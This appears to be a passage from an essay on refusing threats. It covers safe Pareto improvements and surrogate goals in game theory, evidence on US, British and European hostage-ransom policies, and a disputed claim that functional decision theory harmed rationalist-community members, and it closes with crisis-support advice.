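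Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, construct a safe Pareto improvement for a version of Chicken. The second driver has an extra option, "concede", which gives the first driver 8 and the second driver nothing. He would never choose it unprompted, because swerving is always better for him. The drivers agree in advance to write down "dare" or "swerve" and to let what they write determine what they actually do and what they pay each other.

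| What the drivers choose | Original payoffs | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| First dares, second swerves | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| First swerves, second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

If both write "dare", a random draw makes them crash five times in twelve and swerve otherwise, for an average payoff of −2 each. In the other cases the second driver concedes, and the first gives him part of the 8. Every new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5. Rescaling payoffs like this doesn't change which choice is better against any given opponent, so the drivers should choose as they would have before, and neither has to admit that he would have been the one to swerve.

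Without the option to concede, the drivers can bring in an outsider. In that game, a crash gives them a combined −18 and every other outcome gives them a combined 6. They agree never to crash, and to pay the outsider the difference of 24 whenever both write "dare". The outsider buys the right to this payment in advance. If each driver dares one time in six, the right is worth 24 × 1/36, or about 0.67, and selling it raises the drivers' combined expected payoff from 5.33 to 6. Daring is as risky as before, but the drivers now lose money instead of crashing. This works only if selling the right doesn't change how they play.

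Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random games of each size from three to nine options per player. Letting players pay each other made safe improvements available in substantially more of these games than earlier methods did, but it also tended to make it harder for the players to agree on which improvement to use. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept*, Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2025) studied a different setting, where others can verify commitments only afterwards, and showed that it can be computationally hard to decide whether a safe improvement exists.

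DiGiovanni and colleagues partly solve the problem of choosing an improvement. In their model, the players are computer programs that can read each other's code. For example, two AI assistants might be arranging a meeting, with each insisting on the slot its own user prefers. Each user's preferred slot is worth 3 to that user and 1 to the other, a third slot is worth 1 to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. The assistants can agree beforehand to fall back on the third slot if their demands clash. Each user then gets 1, as much as if her assistant had given in completely. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about what players believe, every player will be willing to accept a fallback at least this good.

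In the lethal blackmail case, giving in completely would cost the target $1,000, and the blackmailer would gain nothing by dropping her demand. In a comparable fallback, the target would burn $1,000 and the blackmailer would lift the curse. The blackmailer would have to build this option into the curse before casting it. Even a strict refuser might accept, since the blackmailer gets no reward.

But the exit also removes the blackmailer's risk. Refusal deterred her because she would die if her threat failed. If she loses nothing when a threat fails, she might as well send letters to everybody, and every refuser will have to burn $1,000. The theorem assumes players are certain that nobody will treat them worse for being willing to renegotiate, but this blackmailer would.

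A surrogate goal avoids this difficulty because the harmless threat is as burdensome for the threatener as the original. But once the surrogate goal protects Bob, he has little to lose if his agent refuses a threat, so he might tell it to refuse more often. Alice could foresee this and keep making the original threat.

A threatener who has irrevocably committed to the harmful threat can no longer switch to the harmless one, so a race to commit could rule out the arrangements that would have made losing the race less harmful. *Evals for "SPI-incompatible" behavior and reasoning* (DiGiovanni, 2026) describes how researchers might test AI models for behaviour and reasoning incompatible with safe Pareto improvements.

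## What happens when governments and people refuse

Most of the blackmailers in this debate are hypothetical, but some governments have refused for decades to give in to real threats against people's lives. The United States and Britain say they will not make concessions to terrorists who kidnap their citizens, while several European governments reportedly pay ransoms. Comparing their records is the closest we have to a test of whether refusal deters people from making threats.

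The hostage evidence can test only part of the dispute, because the state that refuses is not the person who dies. The government survives to face the next kidnapper, perhaps with a stronger reputation. Even a causal decision theorist could therefore recommend refusing, if enough future kidnappings depended on it. Fiona would die if she refused, and in the strictest version of her case she has no future threats to deter. The evidence bears on whether refusers receive fewer threats and how much harm refusal does when threats come anyway, but it can't settle what Fiona should do once she has the letter.

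### How the American policy began

In March 1973, members of the Palestinian group Black September took diplomats hostage at the Saudi embassy in Khartoum. When a reporter asked President Nixon about their demands, he answered, "we cannot do so and we will not do so". According to RAND's *Why the U.S. Swaps Prisoners but Doesn't Pay Ransom* (2014), the hostage-takers heard the news in Sudan and within hours murdered two Americans and a Belgian official. Nixon's answer then became general policy.

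Chatham House's *‘We do not negotiate with terrorists’* (2022) likewise traces the doctrine to chance, and notes that some experienced negotiators think it leads to unnecessary deaths. Nixon also spoke too late by Schelling's reasoning, because Schelling thought obstinacy had to come before the threat, and these hostages were already being held in the embassy. If the policy has protected anyone, it has protected later travellers.

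### What refusal costs the hostages

For New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017), Christopher Mellon, Peter Bergen and David Sterman used public sources to build a database of 1,185 Westerners whom terrorists, militants and pirates took hostage between 2001 and 2016. Britain was the only other country they examined that held as strictly as the United States to a policy of no concessions.

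| Nationality | Hostages | Murdered by their captors | Share murdered |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 225 | 41 | 18% |
| British | 137 | 14 | 10% |
| 30 other Western countries | 823 | 35 | 4% |

Among hostages of jihadist groups, 81% of those from European Union countries other than Britain went free, compared with 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans.

These gaps may not be due to the ransom policy, because jihadists were at war with the United States and had other reasons to kill Americans. The gap is even wider in a closer comparison, between hostages held by the same group. Of four Americans ISIS held in Syria, it murdered three, and the fourth died in captivity. It released 14 of the 16 continental Europeans it held there.

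Even that comparison doesn't rule out hatred of America as the cause. Brian Michael Jenkins, who began studying hostage negotiations at the RAND Corporation in 1972, reviews the evidence in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?* (2018) and thinks revenge was a major factor. But he also quotes a 2015 study by Seth Loertscher and Daniel Milton of West Point's Combating Terrorism Center, who point out that jihadists see France much as they see the United States, yet release French hostages far more often than American ones.

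France also allows a rough before-and-after comparison. In 2010 President Sarkozy decided to pay fewer ransoms and attempt more rescues. New America counts 16 French hostage deaths in its database, 12 of them after the failed raid that marked the change. But some of those hostages died in rescue attempts or in reprisals for them, so the figure combines deaths that resulted from refusing to pay with deaths that resulted from raids. The hostage died in 20% of rescue attempts against jihadist captors. In Yemen in 2014, a South African hostage died in an American raid hours before his captors were due to release him for $200,000.

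This is good evidence that refusal makes things worse for people already in captivity, though nobody can say how much of the difference it explains.

### Whether refusal prevents kidnappings

A government might accept those deaths if its policy kept many more people from being kidnapped. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and the number of its citizens taken. Americans were taken most often, with 225 hostages, followed by 148 Italians, 143 French citizens and 137 Britons.

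Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*, reached the opposite conclusion by looking at changes over time. They modeled kidnappings as random events with an underlying rate, looked for dates when that rate shifted, and asked whether it rose after terrorists had won concessions. They estimate that these concessions encouraged 64% to 87% more kidnappings in 2001–2013, depending on the group of countries, and 26% to 57% more in 1978–2013.

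Jenkins reports how often kidnappers won concessions in the cases they studied:

| Hostages' nationality | 1978–2000 | 2001–2013 |
|---|---|---|
| American | 23.1% | 10.7% |
| British | 10.9% | 10.4% |
| European Union, without Britain | 18.8% | 21.1% |
| Ten countries reputed to pay | 20.2% | 23.8% |

Refusers and payers differ less here than their reputations suggest. Kidnappers got something in about one in ten cases involving Americans or Britons, sometimes from another government or a private party, and in fewer than one in four cases involving the countries reputed to pay. The last two groups also share most of their members, so their results aren't independent evidence.

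The two teams disagree partly because they made different comparisons. Mellon, Bergen and Sterman compared nationalities. Americans may top the list because so many of them are abroad, or because of their government's foreign policy, and kidnappers might have taken even more of them if Washington had paid. Brandt, George and Sandler tried to estimate how many more. They argue that the American and British policy prevented an 87% rise in the median rate of kidnappings, but accept that terrorists would still take Americans and Britons out of grievance and for publicity.

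Their approach has a weakness too, because a terrorist group that is growing stronger may win more concessions and take more hostages without the concessions causing the extra kidnappings. Jenkins notes that al Qaeda's kidnappers were active in former French North Africa in these years, where continental Europeans were easier to find than Americans. New America counted people, including those taken by pirates, whereas Brandt, George and Sandler counted incidents, and one incident can involve a busload of hostages. In Loertscher and Milton's data, a single kidnapping in Niger accounts for 22 Italian hostages.

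Both findings could be true. If kidnappers seize whichever foreigners they come across and learn their nationalities later, a French ransom encourages the kidnapping of all foreigners, including Americans. Concessions would then lead to more kidnappings without making any one nationality a more attractive target. Loertscher and Milton's results fit this account. They found little sign that jihadists chose victims by nationality, but once jihadists held hostages, they executed 47% of the Americans and 12% of the other Westerners. Refusal would then protect people only if most governments refused, and a country that refused alone would put its own hostages at greater risk and gain little protection from kidnapping.

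A rough calculation puts the two sets of figures together. Suppose a country that refuses has 100 citizens kidnapped, and captors murder 18 of them, the American rate. Suppose paying would have brought 87% more kidnappings, the highest of the estimates, but that captors would have murdered only 4.3% of the hostages, the rate for countries other than the United States and Britain. Then 187 people would have been kidnapped and

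187 × 0.043 ≈ 8

would have died. For paying to cost as many hostages' lives as refusing, kidnappings would have to more than quadruple.

This calculation assumes that the policy causes the whole gap in murder rates, which surely overstates its effect. If refusal accounts for about 60% of the gap, the two policies lead to roughly the same number of deaths, and if it accounts for less, paying leads to more. The calculation also leaves out the misery of captivity and the people whom terrorists kill with ransom money. Those killings can give a government good reason to refuse even if its refusal deters nobody. New America considers Western ransoms a minor source of income for ISIS, but Jenkins describes kidnapping as a principal means of support for al Qaeda's affiliates in North Africa and Yemen.

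### Kidnappers who pay no attention

The policy is more than forty years old, but many kidnappers still act as if it did not exist. Jenkins suggests that they may not know about it, may not believe it, or may not care.

He examined a database of 356 kidnappings of Americans between 1970 and 2016. Remote tribal groups or lone individuals, who had probably never heard of the US government's position, carried out 18 of them. Unknown perpetrators carried out another 118. Most of these perpetrators seem to have been criminal gangs that wanted money and didn't care whether it came from a government or a family.

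Kidnappers who do know the policy have had reason to doubt it. In the 1980s the Reagan administration secretly sold arms to Iran, expecting Iran to get American hostages in Lebanon released. Some came home, but kidnappers in Lebanon took others. The US government also lets families and companies pay ransoms. President Obama confirmed in 2015 that it would not prosecute relatives for doing so.

Under this arrangement, two parties divide the decision that Fiona has to make alone. The government keeps to the policy, and the family, who have a particular person's life at stake, do whatever will bring him home. Jenkins opposes government ransoms but has worked on cases where private parties paid, and he sees no contradiction in that. The compromise may be humane, but it still gives a kidnapper who wants money reason to expect some.

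Other kidnappers may benefit from a refusal because they want publicity, a human shield or an excuse to kill somebody and blame an obstinate government. A group that holds hostages from several countries can kill the ones nobody will pay for, to frighten the other governments into paying quickly. Like the blackmailer who curses every house in the street, these kidnappers don't choose their victims by predicting who will give in, so refusing gives no protection against them.

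Where kidnappers do respond to a refusal, they may just switch targets. The Argentine government refused concessions in the early 1970s, so the guerrillas began kidnapping corporate executives. Companies paid, and demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government made concessions and Uruguay's didn't, yet by the middle of the decade kidnappings had fallen in all three countries. Jenkins attributes the decline mainly to the destruction of the kidnapping groups, often by brutal means that he does not endorse.

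Jenkins considers the fate of the kidnappers more important than any policy on concessions. Brandt and colleagues found that casualties among terrorists generally did not reduce kidnappings, and they attributed this to the dominance of religious fundamentalists. The two views may not conflict, since Jenkins has in mind ordinary criminals and the guerrillas of the 1970s, who perhaps had more to fear from capture or defeat than fundamentalists did from death.

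More recently, the argument has widened to governments that detain foreigners for political ends. Noronha (2024), in *Rethinking U.S. Hostage Policy in Gaza and Beyond*, reports that incidents in which hostile governments or terrorists took Americans hostage had risen 175% in a decade, and blames American concessions. The rise is worrying, but it is weak evidence that concessions caused it. The figure also counts terrorists and governments together, though their reasons for holding a foreigner can be quite different.

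### What carries over to one person

If the United States has trouble convincing kidnappers that it will refuse, a private person would have much more. A government can point to decades of public refusals, but Fiona may never have received a threat before, so she can't show anyone how she would respond to one. She could announce her policy, but a person who meant to pay would announce the same thing.

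A blackmailer would have to work it out from her behaviour, and people are bad at this. The studies of lie detection and of cooperation between strangers suggest that they often do only slightly better than chance. One commenter on the LessWrong post about the curse says that in real life you might meet a predictor who is right 55% or even 90% of the time, but never a perfect one. On the figures used earlier, refusing the curse makes sense only if the predictor is more than 99.9% accurate.

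A kidnapper can safely predict that most parents will pay to get a child back. He bases this on what parents generally do, so he would expect the same of a mother who had privately resolved to refuse. Her resolve could stop her from paying, but it would not deter him.

A state can also spread the risk among its citizens. It loses some and may save others, and its officials survive to see whether the policy works and change it if it doesn't. France toughened its policy in 2010 and was still paying some ransoms in 2014. A person who dies for a policy can't revise it, though her example might benefit people with similar characters if anyone heard about it. That would be an altruistic reason for her to refuse, and Fiona's reason is self-interested.

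The thought experiments also leave the victim with only two options. Real victims can usually call the police, see a lawyer, stall, leave, or reveal the secret themselves. They can also pay and then help to catch the criminal. Jenkins notes that families in the United States routinely negotiate with kidnappers and pay them, often with the FBI's help. Kidnapping for ransom is still uncommon there because kidnappers are likely to go to prison, so deterrence does not require families to sacrifice anyone.

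A policy of refusing deadly threats is therefore rarely worth the risk to life. It is worth it only if the threatener decides whether to make the threat by predicting how this particular target will respond, the predictions are extremely accurate, and the target has no option besides giving in or refusing. Refusing an ordinary extortionist can still be sensible, since he may return with more demands, but that reason weakens as refusing becomes more dangerous.

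### The claim that the theory has cost lives

The LessWrong post that introduced the lethal curse also claims that living by functional decision theory has led to the deaths of several people in the rationalist community, the loose movement that grew up around LessWrong.

Commenters asked who, when and how. The writer preferred not to give names, but offered to share documents privately and described a pattern. People came to think of their choices as already fixed, the writer said, and no longer felt they could decide anything from moment to moment. Some then did dangerous things because backing down felt like giving in to blackmail. The writer was not certain that the theory was the only cause, but believed it had made the outcomes worse and supplied the worldview behind them.

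Several readers were unconvinced. One asked how the writer could know that the theory was responsible, when these people might have had other serious problems, such as drugs or the influence of others. Another thought that powerful ideas can hurt someone who is already unstable, and that these people had misapplied this one. FDT, for example, is supposed to make it unnecessary to give up one's options in advance. A third pointed out that the theory doesn't require other universes to exist, since an agent can treat the worlds she imagines as a way of working out probabilities.

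The only public evidence for the claim is one person's reading of cases that outsiders can't examine, with no comparison to the many people who have read about the theory and come to no harm. Someone in a crisis may also explain her despair using whatever ideas she already knows, so the theory could shape her explanation without having caused the despair. The writer conceded in the same discussion that all this might be independent of FDT. None of this shows that the claim is false, and the people who raised these objections knew no more about the cases than other readers did.

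Even if the claim were true, it would not show that FDT is mistaken about rational choice. Kagan and Parfit argued that a belief can be useful without being true, and by the same reasoning a true belief can be harmful. But the claim would be a strong reason to teach the theory carefully, because people can easily remember the argument and forget that it depends on a nearly infallible predictor. They are then left with the dangerous idea that one must never back down.

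Some of the fears the writer describes are of threats that nobody has made, such as punishment by a future superintelligence. One commenter replied that a person with such a fear should behave exactly as if the thought had never occurred to her, because responding to imagined threats is what would give anyone a reason to make them. On that reading, following a policy of refusing threats means carrying on with her ordinary life.

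None of these theories gives a person in distress a reason to harm themselves. Under causal and evidential decision theory, even the victim of the curse should pay and live, and Parfit and the later Gauthier would agree. FDT recommends refusal only because being someone who refuses makes her less likely to die, and only when a threatener is acting on an extremely accurate prediction. Distress isn't caused by a prediction of how someone will respond, and being willing to die does nothing to prevent it. No earlier promise or resolution obliges a person to hurt themselves. Anyone who feels that an argument or a commitment requires it should tell someone they trust, or contact a doctor, a crisis line or the emergency services, straight away.
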